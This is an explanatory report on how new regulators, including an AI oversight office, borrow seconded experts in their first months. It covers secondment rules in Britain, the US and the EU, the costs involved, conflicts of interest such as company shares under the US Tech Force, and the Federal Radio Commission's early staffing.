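# Seconding outside experts to staff a new regulator in its first months

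## What a secondment is and why a new regulator uses one

A secondment is a temporary loan of a worker to another organisation, after which the worker is expected to return to their original employer. New regulators use secondments to borrow experts from universities, other public bodies, professional firms or the regulated industry, so that they can start work while still recruiting their own staff. The statute that creates a regulator usually fixes the date on which its duties begin, and from that day firms can apply for licences and the public can complain, but finding, vetting and training people who understand the technology takes months at best.

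A new regulator may be unready to open even after a long preparation period. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, was established in April 2006 and took over the powers of three older commissions at the start of October 2007, when it had 10 of its 25 planned directors and no final business plan. It was "not ready for business", said Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts, in UK Parliament's *Report on Equality and Human Rights Commission published* (2010). Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, pointed to delays in bringing in resources, according to HR Magazine's *Equalities and Human Rights Commission criticised for rehiring redundant senior staff*. The National Audit Office's *Report of the Comptroller and Auditor General on the 2008-09 accounts* (2010) explains that the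 auditor qualified the commission's accounts because the new body had taken back seven former employees of one of its predecessors on short-term consultancy contracts without the Treasury authority it needed. All seven had left under a voluntary severance scheme.

Money shortens the delay less than one might expect. When Britain's transition out of the European Union ended on 31 December 2020, several established regulators took on larger duties. The National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) found that the chemicals division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) raised its staffing by 46% between September 2020 and March 2022, but spent a quarter of its staff time in 2021-22 on training. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Post-Brexit problems for UK regulators* reported that the division was about four years from full capacity. The competition authority had a quarter of its legal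 posts vacant in March 2022. BNN Bloomberg's *UK regulators battling post-Brexit shortages of staff and data* reported that both HSE and the food regulator were short of toxicologists, along with a warning that limited capacity could delay decisions. These regulators already had managers, premises and payrolls, which a new regulator also has to acquire.

A new regulator may not yet exist as an employer when it most needs to hire. In *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024), the Cabinet Office tells British departments to put a new body's chief executive in post before operations start, and to keep that person on the department's payroll until the body can take over. It also reminds them that recruitment and security clearance take time, and considers seconded civil servants appropriate for short, transitional phases. New York's AI oversight office faces the same problem under a statute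 that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The loan and its terms

In a secondment, one organization (the lender) employs a worker (the secondee) and lends them to another (the host, here the regulator), expecting them back. The secondee works under the host's instruction and for the host's purposes, which is how the University of Exeter distinguishes a secondment from a business trip.

In Britain the secondee usually stays on the lender's payroll and in its pension scheme, and the host reimburses the cost. The Civil Service describes this as the standard arrangement and expects a secondment to last between several months and two years. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) adds several details that matter to a regulator planning its first year:

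- All parties must agree the terms in writing before the secondee starts.
- Two years is the normal limit and four the absolute one, and an extension beyond two years needs outside approval.
- The lender, the host or the secondee can end the arrangement on four weeks' written notice.
- A secondee who decides not to go back must resign from the lender, and cannot apply for the host's internally advertised vacancies in the meantime.

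A secondment still takes time to arrange. The Welsh Government allows at least four weeks, and the Civil Service puts secondees through the same pre-appointment checks as any other new joiner. Some also need approval from the Civil Service Commission or a Treasury minister, according to the Civil Service's *GovXchange programme*. Secondment saves time earlier, when the host is looking for a specialist. The host can approach a particular person or a small group of organisations directly, although the Welsh default is still open competition. It also does not have to persuade a specialist to give up a permanent job for a body with no track record.

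### Four arrangements that resemble it

A regulator can also hire someone from industry permanently. That person resigns from their old job, joins the regulator's payroll and answers to its managers. They may return to industry later, but no employer is holding a post for them.

A fixed-term appointment after resignation looks more like a secondment, because both sides know when the job will end. But an engineer on a two-year contract has to find another job when it runs out, perhaps with a firm the regulator oversees, while a secondee already knows which employer they will return to.

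Under a consultancy contract, the regulator buys a specified piece of work, such as a report or a test, and the consultancy chooses and supervises the people who do it. But some contractors work much as employees do. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide from Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the term "embedded contractor" for someone who belongs to an outside firm but trains and works under the client's own arrangements, with no more supervision than an ordinary employee. ONR wrote the guide for companies that run nuclear sites, but a regulator's office can contain people in the same position, so a person's job title does not reliably show who controls their work.

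Of the four arrangements, a seat on an advisory panel ties an expert least closely to the regulator. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, distinguishes advisory committees from other outside expertise by their purpose, which is to comment on the regulator's overall approach and policies, not to supply technical input. Members normally come from outside the regulator's staff. Regulated companies may have seats, so the IAEA wants the membership to reflect a balance of interests and any member with a conflict to sit out the relevant discussion.

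| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Who pays | Does the person go back? | Can they exercise public powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The regulator, as host | Usually the lender, which the host reimburses | Yes, to the lender | Only if the law and the regulator's own delegations allow it |
| Permanent hire from industry | The regulator | The regulator | No expected return | Yes, within the post's authority |
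| Fixed-term appointment after resignation | The regulator | The regulator | No post to return to | Yes, within the post's authority |
| Consultancy contract | The consultancy, to the regulator's specification | The regulator, through a fee | The person never left the consultancy | Normally no |
| Advisory panel seat | Nobody day to day; the panel has terms of reference | Varies; often expenses or a small fee | The person keeps their main job | No, advice only |

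The last column depends on national law more than the others do. Public powers are the acts that bind other people, such as refusing a licence, entering premises or imposing a penalty. Drafting a licence condition is legally different from signing it, and a statute may allow only the regulator's own officers to sign. The IAEA says nuclear regulators should not delegate responsibility for their core functions, however much outside support they use.

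### Why the same person helps and harms

A new regulator lacks expertise largely because many of the experts work for the firms it regulates. A firm knows more than its regulator about how its product works, what it costs to make safe and where it has gone wrong, which economists call information asymmetry. The regulator can demand documents, but it needs some knowledge already to ask for the right ones.

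Pagliari (2012) writes in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation* that banking supervisors need constant, close contact with the market to keep up with it, but that this contact also exposes them to undue influence. He considers the industry's advantage in technical information greater than its advantage in money. Few groups outside the industry are in a position to correct this. A survey he cites found that trade unions, consumer groups, charities and research institutions together made up less than 10% of respondents to consultations on financial rules.

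The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions are steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Pagliari finds Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition the most precise. It requires that the industry intend the shift and act to bring it about, and that the shift be consistent or repeated. A single lenient rule does not qualify, since it could also result from incompetence or chance. Carpenter and Moss also find that capture varies in degree, and that it more often limits a regulator's efforts than defeats them.

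Suppose a new regulator has to design the form on which companies report dangerous failures, and one of those companies lends it an engineer. She knows which faults the monitoring systems already log and which categories staff use to file away the embarrassing ones. Without her, the regulator might ask for data that no company holds. She also knows which reporting threshold would spare her employer most of the paperwork. She could propose that threshold without being dishonest, because it may look reasonable to her if everyone she has worked with thinks it is. Writers on finance call this intellectual capture, meaning influence through shared beliefs rather than reward. The regulator is badly placed to notice it, because it lacks the expertise to check her draft, which is why it borrowed her.

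The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, has long worried scholars because an official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a future employer. The evidence for this is mixed, as Pagliari reports, and some researchers have found that tougher officials are more likely to be hired. Those findings do not fully apply to secondees. A reputation for rigour may help an official who has to impress a range of possible employers, but a secondee from industry already has an employer and will return to colleagues who have read the new regulator's rules.

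Keeping a distance also carries risks. *Regulatory capture* (Pink, 2023), an editorial for Australian and New Zealand regulators, describes a continuum from "collaborative" through "conflicted", "compromised" and "captured" to "corrupted". Pink argues that collaboration is essential in much regulatory work and that fear of capture is a bad excuse for refusing to engage. The continuum is a teaching device that Pink tried out in a workshop, and the editorial does not measure how often regulators move along it. It is still a useful way to frame the practical question of when help with a draft becomes control over it.

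### Why the first months matter most

An expert seconded to a new regulator may write its rules, rather than work within existing ones as they would at an established regulator. Before it can use its powers, a new regulator has to produce a first programme, made up of rules, guidance and a work plan. In it, the regulator decides matters the statute leaves open, such as which companies count as large, what counts as an incident, and which boxes appear on the form.

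Such choices tend to last because companies build software and hire compliance staff around the first version of a form, which gives them a reason to resist changing it. Regulators also reuse the earlier definitions in later rules. A regulator that changes a threshold breaks the continuity of its data and usually has to consult again. The US Federal Radio Commission's General Order 40, which divided up the broadcast band in 1928, set a pattern that outlasted the commission.

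Martin Lodge of the London School of Economics writes in *Regulatory Transformation*, a May 2026 note for a regulators' roundtable, that some capture comes from "structural path dependency" and not from familiarity between officials and firms. He also describes how demands accumulate over the years until the rulebook is so complex that regulators have to clear it out deliberately. His short practitioner's paper gives no count of how many early rules survive, so their persistence is best treated as a strong tendency with a plausible mechanism. If he is right, sending a secondee home does not undo any bias already written into the definitions and thresholds.

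Pagliari also discusses a definition of capture from the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, who asks whether a sector has gained influence out of proportion to the balance of interests envisaged when the system was set up. This test works well enough for a regulator with twenty years of practice. In its first months, a regulator has little practice to compare against, only a statute, and the people drafting its first programme are the ones turning the statute's balance of interests into numbers.

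### The intelligent customer

Somebody on the permanent staff therefore has to be able to judge what the borrowed experts produce. High-hazard industries use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation with enough expertise of its own to specify, question and judge work done by outsiders. ONR breaks this capability into steps: knowing where and when work is needed, specifying it, setting suitable standards, supervising it, and then evaluating and accepting the result. ONR insists on the capability because, according to its guide, decisions about the use and management of contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

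ONR's guide concerns companies that buy engineering work, but the IAEA applies much the same test to regulators. It advises that a nuclear regulator should, at a minimum, have adequate competence in every core and supporting function to frame and manage its requests for technical advice and to understand, evaluate and use the answers. The core functions include writing regulations, authorising facilities, assessing safety submissions, inspecting and enforcing. The standard sets no headcount, so one capable person in a small regulator might cover two functions. But a regulator does not meet the standard if everyone who understands the work of a particular function is on loan.

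ONR lets nuclear companies count staff seconded from a parent company, and some embedded contractors, towards the core capability they must keep, though it prefers direct employees where possible and wants companies to justify the mix. A new regulator has less scope to count secondees this way, because it may not want the same thing as an employer in the regulated industry that lends it staff, whereas a parent company and its subsidiary broadly do. HSE's *Intelligent customer capability* notes that this capability depends on keeping what the organisation has learned. A secondee who leaves after two years takes much of that knowledge away, including why the threshold is ten rather than five, which company objected, and what the data looked like at the time.

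The regulator therefore needs a minimum core of permanent staff early, which is awkward because a shortage of such people is why it is borrowing experts. The core must include someone who can read a draft reporting form, ask a seconded engineer why she set her threshold where she did, and recognise a poor answer, but it does not need to match the secondees' depth of expertise.

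## Who lends the experts, who employs them and who pays

How closely permanent staff need to check a secondee's drafts depends partly on who lent the secondee. An engineer from a regulated company and an inspector from a neighbouring regulator may understand a technology equally well, but if they are designing a form that the engineer's employer will have to fill in, the engineer's drafts need closer checking.

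| Lender | What its people know | Its interest in the outcome | What the secondee returns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another domestic regulator | Inspections, investigations, case files, enforcement | Little money at stake, though it may want to keep a disputed area of work | A similar public post |
| A ministry | The statute, legal drafting, budgets, parliament | The minister's policy, which may include promoting the industry | Managers who answer to a minister |
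| A university | The underlying science and how to test claims about it | Research grants, access to company data, consulting work | An academic post, perhaps with research that industry funds |
| A professional firm (law, audit, consultancy) | How many different companies comply in practice | Clients in the industry, and future sales of advice on the new rules | Client work |
| A regulated company | How the product works, what it costs and how it fails | Direct, since the rules will bind it and its competitors | Its old managers, and often company shares |
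| A foreign regulator | What happened when it wrote and enforced similar rules | Compatible rules, and sometimes the success of its own country's firms | An authority that may negotiate with the host |

Academics often work for outside clients, so experts borrowed from universities may be less neutral than they look. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, borrows many of its scientists from universities. In 2012 it paid 58 of 184 borrowed staff to replace consulting income they had given up, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013). The audit does not list the clients. A regulator would need to ask academics about theirs, because a university job title does not show whether a professor advises a company the regulator oversees.

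A law firm or consultancy may have clients throughout the industry, and someone who helped write the rules can later help it sell advice about them. Public bodies usually have less money at stake, though a ministry that promotes the industry may want gentler rules than the statute calls for. A foreign regulator may hope that the new regulator will copy its approach, so that companies face the same requirements in both countries. The new regulator may want that too, but it should make that decision itself.

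One response is to match the lender to the task. A company engineer can explain what the monitoring systems record, and an inspector from another regulator can set up the case files, without either choosing the reporting threshold. The host has fewer lenders to choose from than the table suggests, because each legal scheme for secondments allows only some of them.

### The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act

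The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profit organisations, but not with commercial companies. Congress meant the Act to strengthen state and local government, and at first agencies used it mainly to send out their own staff. *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that since 1975 they had used it mainly to bring in college and university staff.

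The fullest recent account of how the scheme works is GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). A secondee must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days. The assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The law offers two forms:

- On a "detail", the secondee stays on the lender's payroll, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the salary and benefits.
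- On an "appointment", the agency pays the secondee directly at the federal rate for the post and cannot reimburse the lender for salary.

All four agencies in the review used only details, in which the secondee stays employed by the lender. This lets a professor keep a university salary even if it is higher than the government's. The main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to someone on a detail much as they do to permanent staff. Either organisation can end the detail at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It ends automatically if the secondee stops working for the lender, so a regulator that wants to keep someone who resigns from their university must find another legal basis for employing them.

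GAO chose to examine four agencies that seemed likely to use the scheme often: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, and the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing. Even so, incoming secondees made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020. The Department of Energy started 70 such assignments in those five years, and NASA started 54.

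Officials at all four agencies said they could bring in a secondee faster than they could hire someone or award a contract. This was partly because they mostly approached people they already worked with, without advertising. A new regulator has fewer such relationships, and if it relies on its founders' acquaintances it may end up with people who share one view of the technology. Officials also said that many managers had never heard of the scheme, some universities could not afford to share the cost, and some candidates for the Department of Energy turned down offers because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards.

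The agencies disagreed about whether a secondee could manage permanent staff. NASA let secondees in supervisory posts assess and reward their subordinates, while the General Services Administration did not let secondees supervise. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, clarified its guidance in July 2022. Under that guidance, a secondee may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not write a federal employee's annual rating, take disciplinary action or give rewards.

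NSF did not follow the new guidance. In October 2024 secondees held 27 of its 279 supervisory posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). The total understates their influence, because they held six of the eight assistant director posts and half of the 36 division director posts. Another 827 people, 41% of the workforce, were below them in the chain of command. NSF agreed to comply, but explained that it had a fixed number of senior federal posts and that every directorate had at least one seconded executive. A new regulator can avoid the same difficulty by putting permanent employees in the management posts from the start.

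### What a borrowed expert costs

According to the 2013 audit, NSF's 184 full-time secondees cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent employees in equivalent positions, or $36,448 each.

| Extra annual cost of a secondee at NSF, 2012 | Average per person |
|---|---|
| Salary | $16,420 |
| Temporary living expenses, compared with relocation costs for permanent staff | $7,819 |
| Travel to continue their own research | $5,856 |
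| Pension, health insurance and other benefits | $4,278 |
| Replacement of lost consulting income | $1,836 |
| Reimbursement of state income tax | $239 |
| Total | $36,448 |

Salary was the largest part of the extra cost of using secondees instead of permanent employees, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) matched what the universities paid. It paid 54 secondees more than $179,700, the maximum for a federal employee at the agency, and one assistant director received $301,247. Secondees' living expenses also recur every year, whereas a permanent employee moves house once. The NSF Office of Inspector General did not estimate the cost of the extra administration caused by frequent turnover, so the full difference was probably larger.

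NSF used to ask universities to contribute 15% of secondees' salary and benefits, but this was voluntary, and they contributed for only 32 of the 184 secondees. In the 2017 financial year, NSF began to require 10% for new assignments unless it granted a waiver. It also stopped compensating secondees for lost consulting income and limited the research trips it paid for. According to Freyman's *Rotator Study* (2022), an internal NSF evaluation, universities were contributing to 90% of assignments by 2020. Freyman found that secondees cost more than comparable federal employees until 2018 but less in 2019 and 2020, partly because the cost of the federal employees had risen faster.

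Freyman's comparison covers only salary and benefits. In the earlier audit, those two items made up $20,698 of the $36,448 difference, and much of the rest was living expenses and research travel. The later figures show that NSF closed the pay gap, but not that a secondee now costs less overall.

Other agencies had mixed results when they asked lenders to contribute. GAO found that the lender paid at least 15% of the cost in seven of the nine Department of Energy agreements it examined, saving the department about $33,000 each time. NASA set a goal in 2008 of reimbursing no more than 90% of the cost, but dropped it in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had no money for the rest. Universities have an unusual reason to accept NSF's terms, since a returning scientist brings back knowledge of how a major funder awards its grants. A new regulator cannot offer universities that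 benefit, but a regulated company that lends it staff could learn early how it will apply its rules, which is a reason to be wary of a company that lends staff at a discount.

NSF also paid secondees from its research budget and permanent staff from its budget for running costs. A new regulator with no grant programme would have to pay both from the same budget. On NSF's 2012 terms, ten secondees would cost the regulator about $364,000 a year more than ten permanent employees in the same jobs.

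### Seconded national experts in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is stricter about who can lend it experts, which it says is to protect its independence from private interests. Under its *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), a seconded national expert normally comes from a national, regional or local administration or from an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can also admit someone from an independent, non-profit university or research organisation, or from a body that is in fact part of the public sector. An engineer employed by a company could be seconded only if the commissioner for personnel waived these conditions. The commissioner can do so in exceptional cases and must report regularly on the waivers.

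The expert must have worked for the lender for at least 12 months. The lender continues to pay the expert's salary and remains responsible for social security and pension. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years, and the Commission can renew it up to a total of four years, or six in exceptional cases.

The Commission pays allowances to some experts but not to those it classes as "cost-free". EEA's *National expert allowances 2023* (2023) gives the rates that the European Environment Agency, an EU body in Copenhagen, applied under the same rules. An expert in Brussels received €157.35 a day, or about €4,700 over a 30-day month if the agency pays it for every calendar day. Experts from more than 150 kilometres away received an additional €101 to €888 a month. The host therefore pays a substantial sum even though another government pays the salary.

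The Commission pays only the expenses of a cost-free expert's work. This suits a host with little money, but it favours governments that can afford to place people, and a government may be more willing to pay when the subject matters to its own industry. The rules partly address this. The Commission counts cost-free experts when it allocates staff for the year, and it must monitor the geographical balance of experts in general.

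The rules also limit experts to assisting the Commission's own staff and bar them from middle or senior management duties, even while their boss is away. Experts usually attend outside meetings in a delegation led by an official. An expert who goes alone can only observe or gather information, unless the head of the department has checked for conflicts of interest and given written instructions on what position to take. Only the Commission can approve the results of an expert's work and sign any resulting official documents.

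Before the secondment begins, the department describes the intended duties, and the expert and the lender confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not perform them. They must also report any later change that could create a conflict. This procedure takes little effort, and a new regulator could copy it in its first week, but it depends on the lender recognising its own conflicts.

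The lender can normally recall an expert on three months' notice, or without notice if its essential interests require it. A regulator that relies on one such expert to draft its reporting form could lose that person halfway through. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert*, which closed in November 2025, shows that the Commission's AI Office recruits under these rules too.

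### Loans between British regulators

Britain's competition regulators lend staff to one another through the UK Competition Network, which brings together the Competition and Markets Authority and the sector regulators that share its powers to enforce competition law. Under the two-page *Secondment Principles* agreed by the network's members, a regulator should give due consideration to another member's request for a secondee, but it does not have to agree. It can weigh the effect on its own work and whether advice or training would serve the other regulator better.

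The lender may ask the host to reimburse some or all of the staff costs and to pay any value added tax on the secondment. A new regulator should budget for the tax as well as the salary. The principles also require suitable arrangements for confidentiality and security clearance where a secondment needs them.

A new regulator can borrow an investigator from another regulator for a single dawn raid, a lawyer or economist for one stage of a case, or a case manager until the case closes. It can also borrow someone to prepare new guidance or build a system for managing case files. Secondees can work part-time while continuing with cases at their own regulator.

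Short loans of this kind are less of a burden on the lender, and they suit a regulator that needs a particular skill for three weeks and has no full-time job to offer. They work less well when the new regulator needs expertise that no other regulator has. A competition authority can lend someone who knows how to run an investigation, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a developer has tested an AI model properly.

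### Company shares and the US Tech Force

OPM designed the US Tech Force to bring technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. Some would come directly from technology companies, taking unpaid leave and drawing a government salary while formally remaining company employees. The partner companies include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.

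Such companies pay their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to give an employee shares on fixed dates, when the units "vest". An employee who leaves usually loses any unvested units. Two criminal laws affect whether someone in government can keep them. Section 208 of the federal criminal code prohibits federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Section 209 prohibits them from accepting outside pay for their government work, and both the payer and the recipient can face a fine or prison.

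OPM asked the Justice Department whether the shares would break section 209. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, replied on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). The office considered a hypothetical case in which Company A, a large, diversified, publicly traded company, has a contract with Agency Y. In December 2024, before anyone discussed Tech Force, Company A awarded an employee share units that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. In January 2026 the employee began a year at Agency Y. Four of the twelve instalments would vest during that year.

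In the opinion's first case, Company A has a general policy that covers medical, parental and personal leave and lets managers approve leave for other reasons. In the second, it also has a "civic leave" policy for employees who go into public service. In both cases, the shares continue to vest as long as the employee remains with the company.

The lawyers accepted for the sake of argument that the shares counted as a contribution to salary from an outside source. That left the question of whether they were compensation for government work, which requires an intentional, direct link between the two. The Office of Legal Counsel uses six factors to decide:

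1. Does the agency have substantial dealings with the company? Company A has a contract with Agency Y, but the lawyers thought it unlikely to be a large share of the agency's spending or the company's revenue. They warned that a large contract at a small agency could be a problem.
2. Can the employee influence the government on the company's behalf? OPM said that recruits would work on discrete technology projects at grade GS-14, a senior grade below the executive ranks, and would not hold policymaking posts. It also asked the lawyers to assume recusal from any matter affecting the company, which in their view largely removes the concern.
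3. Has the company said that it intends to pay for government service? Partner companies will confirm that they do not. The lawyers gave this little weight, since a company would hardly say otherwise.
4. Do the circumstances point to another motive? The shares reward past work and encourage the employee to stay with the company. To keep that explanation credible, the lawyers advised that companies should nominate people only after making any discretionary share awards.
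5. Would people outside government receive the same benefit? Staff on medical or parental leave would. The case is stronger if the company has also granted leave for other jobs, which the hypothetical does not specify. Health insurance that only employees on civic leave receive might be a problem.
6. Does the payment depend on government service? Company A fixed the number of shares and their dates in 2024, and government service does not change either.

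Weighing these factors together, the lawyers concluded that the shares could generally keep vesting without breaking section 209. They did not clear any particular person, because each case would depend on its facts. They also left out start-ups, whose policies are less settled, and the elaborate pay packages of top executives. New share awards during government service could still be unlawful in some circumstances.

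One of the assumptions already looks uncertain. OPM told the lawyers that the typical recruit would be young, relatively inexperienced and on a standard pay package. An OPM spokesperson later told Nextgov/FCW that the ruling would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers it was recruiting from partner companies, not its early-career engineers. The managers may still have standard pay packages and do no policy work, but both points would need checking.

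Several of the lawyers' assumptions would fail at a small AI regulator. They drew on an earlier case in which the outside employer was one of an agency's 3,000 contractors and not among its 100 largest. A regulator that oversees a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would deal with each of them constantly. Its secondees also could not easily stay out of policymaking, because much of the technical work in the first months is deciding what the rules will require. Recusal from any matter affecting their employer would rule out most of that work, since almost every rule would apply to that company. The share price of a developer whose whole business is AI may also react more sharply to the regulator's decisions than that of the diversified Company A would.

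These differences would not necessarily make the shares illegal under section 209. If the company had fixed the award long before and treated everyone on leave alike, the evidence about its motives would still favour the secondee, but the secondee's dealings and influence would now count against the arrangement. Section 208 would still apply whether or not the company meant to pay for government service, so a secondee who owned shares in a developer could commit an offence by helping to write the rules that govern it. Neither section covers a US state regulator, such as New York's AI oversight office, which has to apply its own state's ethics law.

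The government argues that people with the skills it needs will not come without the scheme. Technologists who join already take a pay cut, and without the scheme they would also have to give up shares earned through past work. The Office of Legal Counsel cited President Kennedy's 1961 warning that ethics laws could make it needlessly hard to recruit qualified people, and the Supreme Court's later caution against reading section 209 too broadly. The Office also accepted that a company can have innocent reasons for letting staff serve in government, such as its reputation, staff morale or the skills they bring back. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has presented Tech Force as a way for people to move between government and industry without committing a whole career to either.

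The ethics lawyers Nextgov/FCW interviewed were unconvinced. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, considered section 208 the real danger. He said that someone advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Michael Fallings, managing partner of a law firm, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, pointed out that the administration had pushed out thousands of its own technologists before turning to the companies. She thought recruits should leave their company jobs before joining the government.

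Painter's objection does not affect the reasoning on section 209, because OPM had asked the lawyers to assume that there was no conflict under section 208. Fallings's question about loyalty is closer to the purpose of section 209, which is to stop officials from serving two masters. In the hypothetical, the shares vest only while the employee stays with Company A, so a secondee who resigned to take a permanent government job or was dismissed by the company would lose the remaining instalments. The shares may well be a reward for past work, but they also give the secondee a reason to stay on good terms with the company throughout the posting.

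Brown's proposal would remove that tie but shrink the pool of recruits. It is unclear by how much, because neither OPM nor its critics gave figures for how many people would refuse to join if they had to give up their shares. For a small AI regulator, her view is the stronger one, at least for anyone who would help write the rules. Shares are less of a problem for someone who installs the regulator's computer systems and has no part in its decisions about developers.

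### When a company pays but does not lend

A company can also pay for experts without lending its own staff. In January 2026, the UK government had AI fellows funded by Meta, which develops AI models. The fellows are not Meta employees, so they have no job there to return to and no managers there to please. This removes the most direct conflict of interest in the Tech Force arrangement.

Meta can still have influence through its funding. A funder may have a say in which skills the fellows bring or which projects they work on, and a host that wants the scheme to continue has a reason not to upset the funder. Fellows may also hope to work for the funder later. Any such arrangement carries these risks, and they do not show that Meta has influenced the fellows' work.

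The risks of letting a company fund fellows would matter more at a regulator than in a department that uses the fellows to build software. A regulator might have to investigate the company that pays for its engineers, and could lose those engineers if the company decided not to renew the grant. If the regulator accepts such money at all, it would be safer to get the full sum in advance, choose the people and their work itself, and keep them out of decisions about the funder.

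## How borrowed experts write a regulator's first programme

A regulator can keep an expert out of its decisions only if it knows which parts of the drafting are decisions. A first programme goes from statute to published rule in roughly seven steps, and each contains a choice that a permanent official should make. These choices can be hard to spot because much of the work looks purely technical, especially to an official without a technical background.

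| Step | What a borrowed expert contributes | What a permanent official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the duty | What the statute's technical words could mean in practice | Which meaning the regulator adopts, with legal advice |
| List the open choices | The definitions and numbers that the statute leaves out | Which to settle now and which to leave for later |
| Set options | What each option would catch, miss and cost | Whether the range is wide enough, and who else should propose options |
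| Draft | Wording that companies can follow and inspectors can check | The instructions for the draft, and whether the text follows them |
| Consult | A check on the technical claims in the responses | Whom to hear, and how much weight to give them |
| Decide | Answers to questions of fact | The rule itself, by vote or signature |
| Publish reasons | The evidence and calculations | The explanation, in the regulator's own name |

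Suppose a statute requires companies to report "serious" failures of their AI systems. A seconded engineer can explain that the word might cover injuries, financial losses or hours out of service, and that companies already record the hours. An official then has to decide, with a lawyer's help, which of these the legislature meant. If the engineer designs the reporting form around hours because the data exist, she has settled a legal question while doing a technical job.

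An official can lose control most easily when the expert sets the options. If the engineer offers a choice between reporting after 10 hours of disruption and reporting after 20, the official may never consider five. To check for this, the official can ask a second expert, from a different kind of lender, to propose options separately, or ask the engineer for the strictest rule that would work and why she left it out.

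### How the Federal Radio Commission found its experts

American radio was in disorder when Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in February 1927. The year before, a federal judge had ruled against the Department of Commerce's system for licensing stations. McChesney (1991) describes in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* how about 200 new stations then went on the air and few stations avoided frequencies already in use. Congress gave the five commissioners a year to restore order and told them to favour the stations that best served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

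The Federal Radio Commission opened in 1927 in rooms provided by the Department of Commerce, with a small office staff and 732 stations to rearrange. By the end of November 1927, two of the five original commissioners had died and a third had resigned. According to its *Second Annual Report* (1928), the commission had no legal division until 25 June 1928 and no organised engineering division until 1 August 1928, more than 16 months after its first meeting.

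In the meantime it borrowed people from other parts of the government. The Navy lent Captain S. C. Hooper to study high-frequency channels, the Army lent Captain Guy Hill of its Signal Corps, and the Department of Justice lent a lawyer, Bethuel Webster, for particular hearings and court cases. Several specialists also served as temporary technical advisers, including John V. L. Hogan, a consulting engineer, and C. M. Jansky, a professor at the University of Minnesota.

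The commission relied most on J. H. Dellinger, who ran the radio section of the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He helped the commission while in that job, and on 1 August 1928 he became its chief engineer "for a limited period of time". This appointment may have been closer to a fixed-term job than a secondment, since the commission did not describe it as a loan.

The first general counsel, a Chicago lawyer named Louis G. Caldwell, also took the job for a limited period and was not a secondee either. In April 1928 he had represented several broadcasting stations at a hearing, and two months later he was the chief lawyer of the body that would decide their frequencies.

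The commission found it hard to offer permanent jobs because Congress kept renewing its licensing powers for only a year at a time. As Louis Caldwell wrote after leaving the commission, engineers and lawyers had reason to fear that their posts would disappear if radio regulation went back to the Department of Commerce.

### From the Davis Amendment to General Order 40

The commission's main task in 1928 came from an amendment by Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee, which became law on 28 March. Davis and other members of Congress believed the commission had favoured large eastern stations. The amendment required the commission to divide licences, frequencies, broadcasting hours and transmitting power equally among five zones, and fairly among the states in each zone according to population.

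The commissioners disagreed about how quickly they had to equalise the zones. Most of them thought they had to rearrange the whole broadcast band at once. Ira Robinson, who became chairman in April, thought they could equalise the zones gradually as stations applied for changes. They also disagreed about whether two stations that took turns on one channel counted as one station or two. Engineers could not answer either question, but they needed the answers before they could work out how many stations would fit.

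A group of mostly radio engineers gave the commission a plan on 30 March, two days after the amendment became law and one day after Robinson's appointment. The plan divided the 90 channels available to American stations into three classes. Each "exclusive" channel would carry one station, averaging 20 kilowatts. Stations averaging 500 watts would share the "regional" channels, and stations of about 100 watts would share the "local" channels.

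Exclusive channels were meant to solve a real engineering problem. When two stations broadcast at once on the same channel, their signals can combine to produce a whistle, called heterodyne interference, far beyond the area where either station is clear. The whistle was ruining reception in the countryside. Giving one powerful station a channel to itself would let it reach rural listeners without the whistle, but would leave less room for other stations.

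The engineers offered two versions of the plan. One had 50 exclusive channels and 36 regional ones, the other had 30 and 56, and both had four local channels. On 6 April the commission held a conference of radio engineers, chaired by Dellinger, which passed a resolution in favour of the version with 50 exclusive channels.

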